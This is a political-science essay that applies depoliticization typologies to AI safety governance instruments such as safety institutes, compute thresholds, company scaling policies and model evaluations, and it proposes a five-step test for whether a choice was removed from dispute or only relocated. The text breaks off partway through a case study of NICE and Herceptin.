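# Depoliticization Typologies Applied to AI Safety Governance Instruments

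## What depoliticization means, and the four kinds of AI safety instrument

Political scientists use the term "depoliticization" for the ways a choice moves out of open political dispute, or people come to believe that nobody in office can be held responsible for it. The standard example is a government that lets an independent central bank set interest rates. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, traces how researchers first applied the concept to economic policy of this kind, then extended it to other fields and developed typologies. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a natural field to try next because so much of its work relies on expert bodies, numerical limits, written rules and tests. However, the political scientists who developed the concept were not writing about AI, so applying their terms to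 it is a matter of interpretation.

Suppose a company has built a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers and the risk teams at the British and American government institutes now treat an AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, so somebody has to decide whether the company may release the model. A government could set up an expert body and let its staff decide. A legislature could set a numerical threshold in law and attach conditions to every model above it. The company could bind itself in advance with its own rule. Or everyone concerned could agree to release the model if it scores below some level on a test. Under any of these arrangements, a minister can avoid saying publicly that the benefits are worth the risk.

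Real model releases mix the four kinds of instrument. Before releasing its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave access to SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October 2026 and reported their first findings four days later. One finding was that an early variant, with its outer filters switched off, hardly ever refused the requests in one misuse test. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

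Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company would hold back its newest model and limit employees' use of it while researchers strengthened the safeguards. He said the company might wait longer if progress by January fell short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Google had already decided in September to keep its most powerful model from the general public for the time being (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Other managers, or a legislature with the power to intervene, might have decided any of these cases differently.

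Amodei also suggested two ways to give the companies less control over some of this. One was to limit the computing power used for AI research. The other was to block the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards building safer systems. New legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), decide when a pause is warranted.

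### Politics at one remove

Most later writers start from a definition that Peter Burnham gave in 2001, in work on British economic policy. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, a critical chapter on the concept, quotes his definition of depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". "Political character" here means the decision's appearance as something a politician chose and might have chosen differently. Distancing a decision from that appearance need not mean giving up control over it. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, argues that officials who distance themselves from a contested decision may "paradoxically enhance political control".

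The Bank of England is an example. In 1997 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, gave the Bank the power to set interest rates, but the Treasury continued to set the inflation target. When mortgage costs rose, ministers could say that a committee of economists had set the rates, even though the committee was working to the government's target.

Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller offered a wider definition in *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006). Politicians may start to govern a decision indirectly through a tool, mechanism or institution, try to persuade the public that they can no longer reasonably be held responsible for it, or do both. The indirect arrangement can exist without the public belief, and vice versa. A minister may hand a decision to an agency and still be blamed when it goes badly, or may keep every formal power and convince voters that the markets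 leave no alternative.

Flinders and Buller also thought the word "depoliticized" misleading because it suggests that the politics has gone. In their view, the politics remains and only the arena or the process for reaching the decision changes, which they called arena-shifting. For example, if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal and empowered CAISSI to order pauses, companies and campaigners would still disagree about when a pause was worthwhile. They would take the disagreement to CAISSI's staff, the courts, and whoever appointed the director.

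If politics always remains, it is hard to see how any choice could be removed from politics, and the concept of depoliticization looks empty. Resolving this problem depends on what one counts as politics.

### Narrow and broad senses of politics

Politics in the narrow sense consists of elections and the work of ministers and legislatures. The broader sense includes any collective choice that could have been made differently, whoever makes it.

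The political scientist Colin Hay is the usual authority for the broad sense. His *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) starts from problems that individuals or firms cannot solve by each pursuing their own interest. No corporation can afford to pay for environmental protection unless it is confident that its competitors will do the same, so some authority has to decide for all of them. A developer that delays a dangerous model while its rivals press ahead is in much the same position. Leighton's review, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, quotes Hay's full definition, which ties politics to "agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". That excludes what fate or necessity determines and what concerns only one individual, but it does not exclude companies.

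Distinguishing the two senses mostly resolves the puzzle. Arena-shifting describes a choice that leaves politics in the narrow sense but remains political in the broad sense. A choice leaves politics in the broad sense only when it stops being a choice in practice, either because people take the outcome for a fact of nature or because there is nobody left they could ask to change it.

Whether a decision was depoliticized therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the blocks on biology questions in one of its models by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or harm. In the narrow sense, Anthropic depoliticized nothing, because no minister or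 legislature handed it the decision. In the broad sense, the decision was political from the start, because it involved a trade-off between the convenience of many researchers and a small chance of disaster for people who had no part in the decision, and another company could have drawn the line elsewhere. Whether Anthropic also depoliticized the decision in this sense depends on whether it presented the change to the public as a trade-off or as the correction of an error rate.

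Whether a law depoliticizes a decision depends just as much on the starting point. A law that let CAISSI order pauses would be depoliticization if the alternative were a vote in Congress on each pause. But companies now decide for themselves, and compared with that, the law would be politicization because a public body would take over a private decision. People who argue about whether expert regulation of AI is undemocratic often assume different baselines without saying so.

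Political scientists disagree about how broadly to define depoliticization. Matt Wood, summarising work with Flinders, defines it as a narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics, and criticises earlier studies for looking mainly at ministers and missing the media, interest groups and ordinary people. In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood adds that an issue can be handled at arm's length from government and still provoke fierce public argument, as with IVF treatment. Burnham prefers the narrower definition and warns that the broad one tends to lead to the bland claim that depoliticization is everywhere.

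Burnham's warning is fair, but the narrow sense of depoliticization covers only what ministers give away. Companies make most decisions about releasing AI, so the narrow sense would exclude nearly all of them. It seems better to use the broad sense to identify the choices, and then the narrow sense to ask whether elected politicians ever had the power to make each one.

*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* raises a different objection, that Hay's scheme shows how issues move between spheres but doesn't explain why, because it locates the causes in people's perceptions and neglects the market order that shapes them. The chapter also recalls a much older usage from 1962, when the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand described politics turning into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". Discussions of AI testing can sound like that, because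 participants talk at length about how to measure a danger but rarely about how much of it to accept.

### The four kinds of instrument

A safety institute is a government body, staffed largely by technical experts, that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the United States has CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI as a main contact point for industry, with the job of developing guidelines, helping companies write voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements. CAISSI's staff therefore decide what to test and what to recommend as good practice, but not whether a company may release a model, which is why Amodei's proposal would need a new law.

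Compute thresholds are numbers in laws or regulations that single out models by the amount of arithmetic that went into making them. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects those numbers a little at a time. Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. Engineers call one such step a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole process is the training compute. For language models a common rule of thumb is

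training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need some 285 years to do it, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. The European Union's AI Act has a line at 10²⁵ FLOP, and this imaginary model would fall just short of it. Legislators and regulators choose such numbers. What they usually settle in doing so is which developers owe extra duties, such as testing and reporting, and a model above the line can still go on sale.

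A scaling policy is a company's published set of rules on which safeguards must be in place as its models become more capable. OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before its models had the abilities it covered, as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response. The framework sorts models into named levels. A model counts as "High" in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied that level to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first of its models to reach the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) still released it, but planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first. Under a scaling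 policy, the company's managers decide which safeguards a release needs and sometimes whether it has to wait, and they can also rewrite the policy.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that somebody uses to inform a decision. Companies, government institutes and outside groups all run them. SecureBio put expert-level virology questions to GPT-6.2 Astra, set it multi-step tasks, counted how often it refused hazardous requests, and had virologists question it by hand. With its biological filters off, an early variant answered about 61% of the virology questions correctly, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio states explicitly that this score, which excludes every question the model refused, measures underlying knowledge and gives little indication of how much help an ordinary user would get from the released product.

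Somebody also has to decide what to measure. One candidate is "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites public comment until 22 February on a draft about how to measure uplift ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The White House was less open about its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the administration settled the details of the tests in August, an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

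Test results alone can't answer the original question. Experts score 21.6% and the model scores 61%, but a person still has to judge whether that is too much, given the safeguards and the good the model might do. People also made judgments, and could have made different ones, when they chose the 10²⁵ threshold in the European law and the word "meaningfully" in OpenAI's definition. Which of these choices are now closed to dispute, so that outsiders can't get any identifiable person to defend or change them, and which have only moved somewhere else where they can still be disputed?

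## Two typologies of depoliticization and how they combine

Flinders and Buller classify the methods politicians use to move an issue, while Colin Hay classifies the places it can move between. Using both typologies helps to tell whether a choice has closed or only moved. The two are easy to confuse because later writers use the word "discursive" in both, with different meanings.

### Principles, tactics and tools

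Flinders and Buller distinguish three levels of depoliticization. The principle is a general belief that politicians should govern an issue indirectly. The tactic is the type of method they choose for doing so, and the tool is the particular body, number or argument they use. Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe*, trace the scheme to the political scientist Peter Hall. In AI safety, the principle might be that elected politicians should stay out of decisions about individual models. A legislature could then adopt a numerical rule as its tactic, with the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as the tool.

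People who object at one level may agree at another. An engineer who thinks 10²⁵ is the wrong threshold disputes the tool. Someone who would rather have an agency examine each model disputes the tactic. Someone who thinks parliaments should vote on the most dangerous models rejects the principle, and raising the threshold to 10²⁶ won't address that objection.

Under institutional depoliticization, politicians set the broad aims and leave daily decisions to an appointed body. The usual argument for it is that specialists know more than politicians and don't have to win elections, so they can act early even when the action is unpopular. Politicians keep some control through the body's remit, budget and appointments, and they can blame the body if things go badly.

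Rule-based depoliticization means adopting an explicit rule in advance, so that officials have little left to decide when a case comes up. The rule has to be simple enough for outsiders to check, because much of its value comes from showing them that the government kept its word. It also gives ministers a reason to refuse lobbyists who want an exception.

In preference-shaping, politicians use ideology or rhetoric to persuade people that an issue lies outside politics, or ought to. This requires no new body or rule. Voters who believe that no government can stop a factory from moving abroad will not expect theirs to try. Preference-shaping appeals to politicians because it relieves them of demands they can't meet. Wamsley describes some writers in the 1970s who warned that interest groups and vote-seeking politicians were placing so many demands on the state that countries would become ungovernable.

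Economists had a more precise argument for rules and independent agencies, which they call the time-inconsistency problem. In its simplest form, a government dislikes inflation, π, but enjoys a short boom whenever inflation turns out higher than πᵉ, the rate that the public expected. It tries to minimise the loss

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where b is how much it values the boom. Once workers and firms have signed their wage contracts, πᵉ can no longer change, and the government does best by choosing π = b. But the public can work this out too, so it expects inflation of b from the start. There is then no surprise and no boom, and the government has only a loss of ½b² to show for its inflation. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, and the public believed it, employment would be the same and the loss would be zero. A rule does this by fixing π in advance. An independent bank does it, at least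 partly, by giving the decision to people with a smaller b.

A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models has a similar problem, because the promise is easy to make but much harder to keep once a rival is about to launch. However, the algebra only shows how to stick to a goal. The formula already includes how much a country should care about inflation compared with jobs, which is the sort of choice Hay would call political.

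### The tactics in British monetary policy

Flinders and Buller applied their scheme to British monetary policy. In the decades after the Second World War, British governments had often politicized economic policy. Buller and colleagues, drawing on Burnham's work, recount that ministers took industries into public ownership, drew up national plans and negotiated prices and wages with employers and unions. Voters could see that ministers were responsible when these efforts failed.

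In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government published targets for the growth of the money supply, roughly the notes and coins in circulation plus bank deposits. The target for the first year was 7–11%. The theory was that inflation follows money growth, so keeping to the targets would bring inflation down. Money growth went far over the target, but inflation fell anyway, from nearly 22% in 1980 to below 4% in 1983. Meanwhile the Treasury added two other definitions of money in 1982, introduced a much narrower one in 1984, and gave up on the original within a few years.

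The targets failed to constrain ministers. The government kept missing them, and the severe recession and high interest rates better explain why inflation fell. But the targets did let ministers present those interest rates as arithmetic, when they might otherwise have had to defend them as a decision to accept more unemployment. It is hard to tell how many voters accepted this. The targets can't have shielded ministers from much, because unemployment passed three million and remained a bitter political issue.

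In October 1990 the government adopted a stricter rule by joining the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which obliged it to keep the pound within a set range against other European currencies, above all the German mark. It had to set interest rates at whatever level would keep the pound in that range. Ministers couldn't quietly redefine this target, because currency traders could check it at any moment. On 16 September 1992 traders sold so many pounds that the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and then left the ERM, all in one day. The Conservatives' reputation for managing the economy never recovered while they were in office. The ERM was strict enough that everyone could see when the policy failed, unlike the money-supply targets, which had been too loose to bind anyone.

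In 1997 the new Labour government used the institutional tactic when it made the Bank of England independent. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee vote on interest rates, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The Treasury kept a legal power to overrule the committee in an emergency.

Gordon Brown relied on a rule for the government's own budget and let the Treasury judge whether he had kept it. His Golden Rule allowed borrowing only for investment, measured over a whole economic cycle. In 2005, when he was at risk of breaking it, the Treasury decided that the current cycle had begun in 1997, two years earlier than it had previously said. This added an earlier surplus to the calculation and made the rule easier to meet. The Treasury could also change the Bank's inflation target, and did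 so in 2003 by switching to a different price index, but it had to do that openly, and official statisticians still measured inflation.

Wamsley points out that British governments have often broken or adjusted their fiscal rules, yet the rules remain central to budget policy. One explanation Wamsley cites is that governments use the appeal to discipline as a way of governing, whether or not the rules restrain them.

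By the late 1990s the three tactics reinforced each other. Ministers told voters that global markets left them little choice about economic policy, which made a fixed inflation target seem like common sense. Because the target settled how much inflation the country should accept, the committee's job at the Bank was narrow enough to leave to economists. The committee also made the target credible, because ministers facing an election no longer controlled interest rates. Without the committee, the target would have been as easy to fudge as the money-supply targets. If the committee had been given no target, it would have had to choose one, and people would soon have questioned why an unelected body was making that choice.

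The rhetoric had also changed since 1980. Wamsley takes up Hay's distinction between "normative" neoliberalism, the moral crusade for free markets in the Thatcher years, and the "normalised" neoliberalism that followed, when centre-left governments described the same policies as unavoidable. People are more likely to oppose a moral crusade than policies they believe are unavoidable, so the later rhetoric was probably more effective as preference-shaping.

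### Hay's spheres and the movements between them

Hay bases his typology on a broad definition of politics, in which people can make political choices in any of three spheres. The governmental sphere contains ministers and legislatures. The public sphere, outside government proper, contains independent agencies, the media, campaign groups and companies. In the private sphere, individuals and households decide for themselves. The realm of necessity lies outside all three spheres and has no politics, because nobody has a choice there.

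An issue becomes more political as it moves towards government. People who questioned the Church's authority brought religion out of the realm of necessity by treating something ordained as open to choice. Campaigners can then turn a private matter into a public one, and a successful campaign may end in legislation. Hay's examples include smacking children, which was long a matter for parents and later became one for governments.

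Depoliticization moves issues in the opposite direction, and Wood and Flinders named each step. Governmental depoliticization is the move from government to the public sphere, as when ministers hand a power to an agency. Hay also includes the sale of state industries in the 1980s. Societal depoliticization is the move from the public sphere to the private. Buller and colleagues give the example of people coming to see obesity as the individual's responsibility and no longer looking to business or government. Discursive depoliticization is the move from the private sphere to the realm of necessity. A government attempts this when it blames globalisation for an unpopular policy and says it has no alternative.

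These names don't fit Hay's scheme perfectly. Wood describes societal depoliticization as a loss of attention, in which the media, interest groups, politicians and celebrities talk about an issue less than they did. In the obesity example, responsibility passes to the individual, but newspapers may still discuss diets every day. Responsibility can shift to individuals without a loss of attention, and attention can fade without that shift. For example, people may talk a lot about how to use chatbots sensibly while assuming that it is each user's own business, or the press may lose interest in a safety law that still binds every developer.

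An issue can also undergo the last movement while getting a lot of attention. Wood's example is immigration, which can dominate public debate and still be depoliticized if the only policy anyone discusses is to limit it as far as possible. Climate change is also depoliticized when people talk about it constantly but as something humans can do nothing about.

Issues can also move down more than one step at a time. According to Leighton, Hay argues that states have shifted responsibility for welfare and the environment partly to the public sphere and partly straight to individuals. A government that asks people to recycle more, instead of regulating packaging, skips the public sphere.

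### Combining the two

Flinders and Buller's tactics describe how a politician moves a choice, and Hay's spheres describe where it starts and ends. Because these are separate questions, the two typologies can be combined in a grid. The only real obstacle is that "discursive depoliticisation" has two meanings. Buller and colleagues use it for the preference-shaping tactic, while Wood and Flinders use it for a movement into the realm of necessity.

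The tactic and the movement can occur separately. A minister who says that only scientists should judge AI models is using words to move a decision to an agency, but isn't claiming that nobody has a choice. People can also come to think of an outcome as inevitable without any politician telling them so. For clarity, "discursive depoliticization" is best kept for the tactic of presenting a choice as a necessity or as having one correct answer. The "discursive arena" can then mean the level of language and assumption at which an issue appears either as a choice or as fate, which is where Wood and Flinders' third movement takes place.

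The table gives one AI example for each combination that seems possible. Some examples are typical situations rather than particular events, and the CAISSI case is only a proposal.

| Tactic | From government to the public sphere | From the public to the private sphere | From the private sphere to necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Congress lets CAISSI decide when developers must pause. | An institute gives a model's test results only to its developer, and the press has nothing to discuss. | No clear example |
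| Rule-based | EU legislators set a line at 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers work out which side of it their models fall on. | A developer's terms of use make each customer responsible for misuse. | Managers say that company policy leaves them no choice about a release, although they could rewrite the policy. |
| Discursive | A minister says that only technical experts can judge whether a model is safe. | Officials tell parents that children's safety with chatbots depends on supervision at home. | A developer says that rivals will build the same model anyway. |

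In the European example, the law itself remains in the governmental sphere and legislators can amend it, but they gave up the chance to decide about each model separately. The same law also moved the issue towards government if the comparison is with having no special duties for developers.

The cell that combines delegation to a public body with the realm of necessity is empty because a body with a name and a director is evidence that somebody is deciding something. Its staff may describe a decision as a mere finding, but then they are using the discursive tactic. For a similar reason, a rule can push a choice into the realm of necessity only with help from language. For example, an appeal to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works as an appeal to necessity only if listeners forget that the company's managers can change the framework.

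The grid classifies actions, so a single instrument can appear in several cells. A legislature might set up an institute to test models, which moves the matter out of government. The institute might then keep its results confidential, which takes the matter out of public debate, and a developer might later cite a good result as proof that there was only one reasonable decision. Classifying the institute as a whole would miss most of these actions. A separate test is needed to determine whether outsiders can still challenge a choice after it has moved.

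### Other possible tactics

Burnham lists one technique that Flinders and Buller's three tactics do not clearly cover. Governments can open a decision to outside checking so that it looks free of political interference. Buller and colleagues give the example of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which the British government created to keep official figures independent of ministers. The government still sets taxes and spending, but it has given the Office the power to vouch for the figures behind those decisions. SecureBio played a somewhat similar role before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI decided what to do about SecureBio's findings.

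Other candidates are constitutional, judicial and conventional depoliticization, along with "scientization". Constitutional depoliticization puts a choice into a document that an ordinary majority can't amend, as some countries have done with limits on government borrowing. It is best treated as a very rigid form of the rule-based tactic.

Judicial depoliticization leaves the choice to courts or arbitrators, usually under a law that politicians passed. Alen Toplišek, in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, regards this as a central mechanism of liberal government because it lets legislators hand political responsibility to legal bodies that then rule according to market efficiency. Courts, like agencies, are at arm's length from ministers. But they have to wait for somebody to bring a case and then hear both sides, so a dispute over an AI release might become more open if it went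 to court.

Depoliticization by convention means that politicians leave a subject alone out of habit. For example, British parties usually let their members of parliament vote as they like on abortion, though no law requires it, and this helps keep the issue out of election campaigns. Convention is the strongest candidate for a fourth tactic because it involves no appointed body, written rule or argument. It would be easy to overlook in AI policy. If governments got used to letting developers choose their own release dates, there might be no document recording that decision.

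Scientization turns a question about values into one for scientists. Writing about the scientization of politics in the 1960s, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished a system in which experts advise on how to reach goals that politicians choose from one in which the experts' findings seem to determine the goals as well. Toplišek finds something similar in economics, where markets came to look like natural mechanisms partly because economists and universities described them that way, even while states constantly intervened to keep them going.

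In practice, scientization combines the other tactics. It usually involves an expert body, a measurement, and a claim that the measurement settles the matter. Scientization belongs mainly under the discursive tactic because the claim is what depoliticizes the issue. For example, the 61% score that SecureBio measured on its virology questions is ordinary science, but it would be scientization to claim that science shows 61% is acceptable.

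### Criticisms of the typologies

Fawcett and Marsh (2014) criticise Flinders and Wood's account in *Depoliticisation, Governance and Political Participation* and argue for a "metagovernance" approach. Metagovernance means setting the terms on which others govern, for example by deciding who runs an agency or what it must publish. On this view, a government that hands over a decision may still control the conditions under which it is made. They also think that depoliticization and repoliticization happen at the same time, and that researchers need to recognise both.

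Hay defended the earlier work in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice* (2014). He agrees that movements in both directions matter, but argues that the first writers on depoliticization had already supplied the concepts for describing them. He thinks the newer case studies rely heavily on those concepts, and would call them a "second generation" rather than a "second wave". He is right about the spheres, which allow movement upwards as well as down. His defence is weaker for the grid, which doesn't show who sets an agency's terms. If Congress let CAISSI order pauses, the grid would show the transfer but not who appoints the director, which could matter more.

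Toplišek objects that Hay makes depoliticization look neutral. Sorting issues by sphere makes the sale of a state industry and a campaign for greener shopping look like the same kind of event, and it hides the interests behind each. Toplišek also replaces the straight line from government down to necessity with a cycle, in which depoliticization provokes social movements and new parties that push issues back into politics. In this account, the state can retreat from economic decisions, leaving them to markets and experts, while extending its supervision of citizens.

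The objection has some force for AI, although Hay does discuss the influence of free-market ideas, as Toplišek acknowledges, and a classification can be useful without explaining what it classifies. In the table, a developer's terms of use and official advice to parents both move responsibility to individuals. The terms of use protect the company that wrote them, whereas officials may gain little from their advice except an excuse for not regulating. It would therefore help to ask who benefits from each move when using the grid.

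Wamsley argues that Burnham's Marxist theory is too general. It treats depoliticization as a permanent function of the capitalist state, which makes it hard to explain why depoliticization is stronger in some periods than in others. Wamsley also argues that Hay's followers study particular tactics and tools so closely that they lose sight of the wider balance of power.

Wamsley's alternative draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that a ruling class governs partly by consent, which it wins by presenting its own interests as everybody's. When people desert the parties that used to represent them, a crisis follows that may take decades to resolve. Wamsley interprets the populist movements that grew after the 2008 financial crisis as a revolt of this kind against government by experts and rules. Yet expert bodies have gained power in the same years. When Liz Truss's government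 alarmed financial markets with its "mini-budget" in 2022, the Bank of England's response helped return economic policy to the Treasury, the Bank and the official forecasters.

Wamsley's theory might explain why arrangements that voters tolerated in 1997 angered many of them twenty years later, which neither typology can explain. But the theory is hard to test. Other scholars attribute populism to economic insecurity or to a backlash against social liberalism, and the same election results fit all these explanations fairly well. The theory also gives little help with individual instruments, and Wamsley accepts that the typologies are better suited to studying concrete policies.

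Some critics think the concept of depoliticization now covers far too much. Their clearest target is the literature on "post-politics", which treats depoliticization as the condition of a whole society in which a free-market consensus has crowded out dissent. Buller and colleagues report Jonathan Dean's criticism that this account is close to an academic folk tale, which scholars repeat with little evidence. They add that if depoliticization were that complete, it would be hard to see how anyone could begin to resist it.

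Burnham's narrower definition avoids this charge, but Buller and colleagues think it excludes too much. Governments depoliticize an issue to influence people outside the state, and those people may refuse to go along. Ministers who have given up a responsibility are also unlikely to take it back unless somebody presses them to, so a definition confined to ministers leaves out the people who might press them.

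A broad definition of depoliticization is safe enough if anyone who uses it has to specify which choice moved, who moved it and by what tactic, where it moved from and to, and what would have happened otherwise. The claim that "AI governance has become technocratic" is too general because it includes none of these details.

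## How to tell a choice that was removed from one that only moved

Political scientists have no standard test for whether outsiders can still challenge a choice after it has moved. The five-step procedure below is new, but its criteria come from the two typologies and from Wood's research on health policy, which offers a way to check who really makes a decision. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) comes closest to applying such a test to technology. It traces ad blockers, spam filters and two other technologies over time and asks when users lost the ability to challenge how each one worked. It draws lessons for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) but doesn't cover safety instruments.

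### The five steps

Step 1 is to split the instrument into six choices. Suppose a law tells developers to test every model above a certain size for its usefulness to bioterrorists, and to delay any model that scores too high. Somebody had to settle:

1. which harms count (biological weapons, but perhaps not fraud);
2. who has to comply (developers of models above the size limit);
3. how to measure danger (the test);
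4. how much risk to accept (the highest score that still allows a release);
5. what happens when a model crosses the line (a delay);
6. who may change the rule (the legislature, or an agency acting for it).

People often confuse measuring danger with accepting risk, because a single test score seems to settle both. Some instruments settle only one or two of the six choices, so it is worth finding out who settles the others, perhaps without announcing it.

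Step 2 is to set the baseline by finding out who made each choice before the instrument existed, and how openly. Step 3 is to name the tactic and the arenas, which mostly helps decide where to look next. If politicians used the institutional tactic, the important documents are the new body's terms of reference and its appointments. If they used a rule, the important documents are the records of who chose the number and who can amend it. The discursive tactic may leave only speeches and press releases.

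Step 4 is to ask who decides now, whether outsiders can see the decision and the reasons for it, how they could get it reversed and what that would take, and whether anyone does challenge it. The answer to "who decides" has to be a person, an office or a committee, not "the science" or "the market". A challenge takes time and expertise as well as money, and critics who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also risk losing that access.

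Gamba and colleagues found three conditions that allowed groups of users to keep challenging a technology: access to the relevant information without the company's cooperation, infrastructure the company didn't control, and a formal way to dispute decisions. Infrastructure matters because outsiders may be able to read all of a developer's test results and still be unable to run a test themselves.

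A lack of challenges is hard to interpret, because people may be content, may have given up, or may not know that anyone made a choice. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu attributes this to efficient administrations absorbing errors internally, so that fewer become public. The figures would look the same if those countries simply had fewer failures. Silence is therefore weak evidence unless something else shows that people knew about the choice and had a way to object.

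Step 5 is to give each choice a verdict. A choice is removed if outsiders have no way to make any identifiable person defend or change it. It is relocated if other people now make it elsewhere and outsiders can still challenge them. It is hidden if somebody still makes it but outsiders can't see it well enough to challenge it. It is newly opened if it was private or unnoticed before the instrument existed and people can now dispute it. A choice that hasn't moved needs no verdict.

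Hidden and removed choices can look alike from outside. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that all the documents became public. The choice is hidden if outsiders could then challenge it, and removed if they would still have nobody to take their objection to. A choice is harder to classify when challenging it requires a court case that only a large company could afford. It seems best to call such a choice relocated and state the cost, because otherwise almost any choice could count as removed for somebody.

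### The baseline problem

Many choices in AI safety were first made inside companies, which is why a law letting CAISSI order pauses could count as politicization. Secrecy matters as well as who decides, because a developer's managers could keep to themselves which dangers they looked for and how they tested for them. If an agency takes over such decisions, publishes its criteria and lets people appeal, the public can challenge decisions it previously couldn't see.

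The best default baseline is the arrangement that came before, because there is usually evidence about it. Full democratic control is little help in telling instruments apart, because almost all of them fall short of it, as did the private arrangements that agencies replaced. It may still be a fair standard for criticising an agency.

Whether a choice was removed also depends on what would have happened without the instrument. Companies might sign a voluntary testing agreement while legislators are preparing a stricter law, and the legislators might then drop the law. Some choices would be more open than they were before the agreement, but less open than they would have been under the law. A critic who says that the agreement prevented the law needs separate evidence, such as legislators citing the agreement as their reason for dropping the bill.

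Some choices are too new to have an earlier version to compare against. For example, nobody had to decide how much help with virology models should give until models knew enough virology to be dangerous. In such cases, the nearest baseline is probably how the developer treated its previous model.

Gamba and colleagues describe a case in which the baseline rules out depoliticization. Recommender systems choose which videos or posts a user sees on a large platform, and the platforms have controlled the data, the machinery and the goals since they launched these systems commercially. People may well object to that control, but the choice was never in public dispute, so nobody could have removed it.

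European rules that took effect in 2018 forced firms offering robo-advisers, which are automated services that invest customers' savings, to reveal how they classified a customer's tolerance for risk. That would make the classification criteria newly opened. According to Gamba and colleagues, firms then moved their discretion into the design of the questionnaires and the choice of default funds, which the rules constrained less. They call this "nested re-embedding". Their evidence for the timing is thin, because the audits they cite date from about 2018 to 2020 and can hardly show what firms did before the rules. Even so, a choice that a regulator opens may not stay open, so a verdict should include its date.

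### NICE and Herceptin

Wood (2015), in *Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis*, examined whether an expert body, NICE, could keep ministers out of a decision while patients and newspapers were demanding that they step in. The health secretary Frank Dobson set up NICE in 1999 to take decisions about funding drugs on the National Health Service (NHS) away from politicians. It was also supposed to end the "post-code lottery", in which a patient's chance of getting an expensive drug could depend on where she lived.

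For each drug, university researchers estimate what an extra quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, would cost. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The calculation is

cost per QALY = extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra QALYs it provides.

A hypothetical drug that costs £16,500 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY has an extra cost of £33,000 per QALY. For more than 20 years NICE compared such figures with a range of £20,000 to £30,000, so this drug would have been hard to recommend. A committee of practitioners from outside NICE considers the evidence and makes a recommendation. At the time of Wood's case, primary care trusts, the local NHS bodies that paid for treatment, had three months to act on it.

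In May 2005 Roche presented trial results suggesting that its drug Herceptin could halve the rate at which one aggressive form of breast cancer returned after early treatment. The drug had no European licence for that use, so NICE could not yet begin its appraisal, and each trust decided for itself whether to pay. Campaigners, helped by a public relations firm, delivered a petition with 34,000 signatures to Downing Street. *The Sun* urged the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, to make the drug available immediately.

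Wood wanted to know whether ministers had interfered in the appraisal. The study draws on 16 interviews, counts of newspaper articles, parliamentary debates and official documents. Wood also made a freedom of information request for all correspondence about Herceptin between the Department of Health and NICE from May 2005 to the start of September 2006. If ministers had been interfering, one would expect many emails when the pressure was greatest, but there were 25 in the whole period. In October and November 2005, when national newspapers published 136 articles about the drug, the department and NICE exchanged eight emails, all about handling the press. Most of the others concerned the department's formal duties to refer the drug to NICE and comment on the appraisal.

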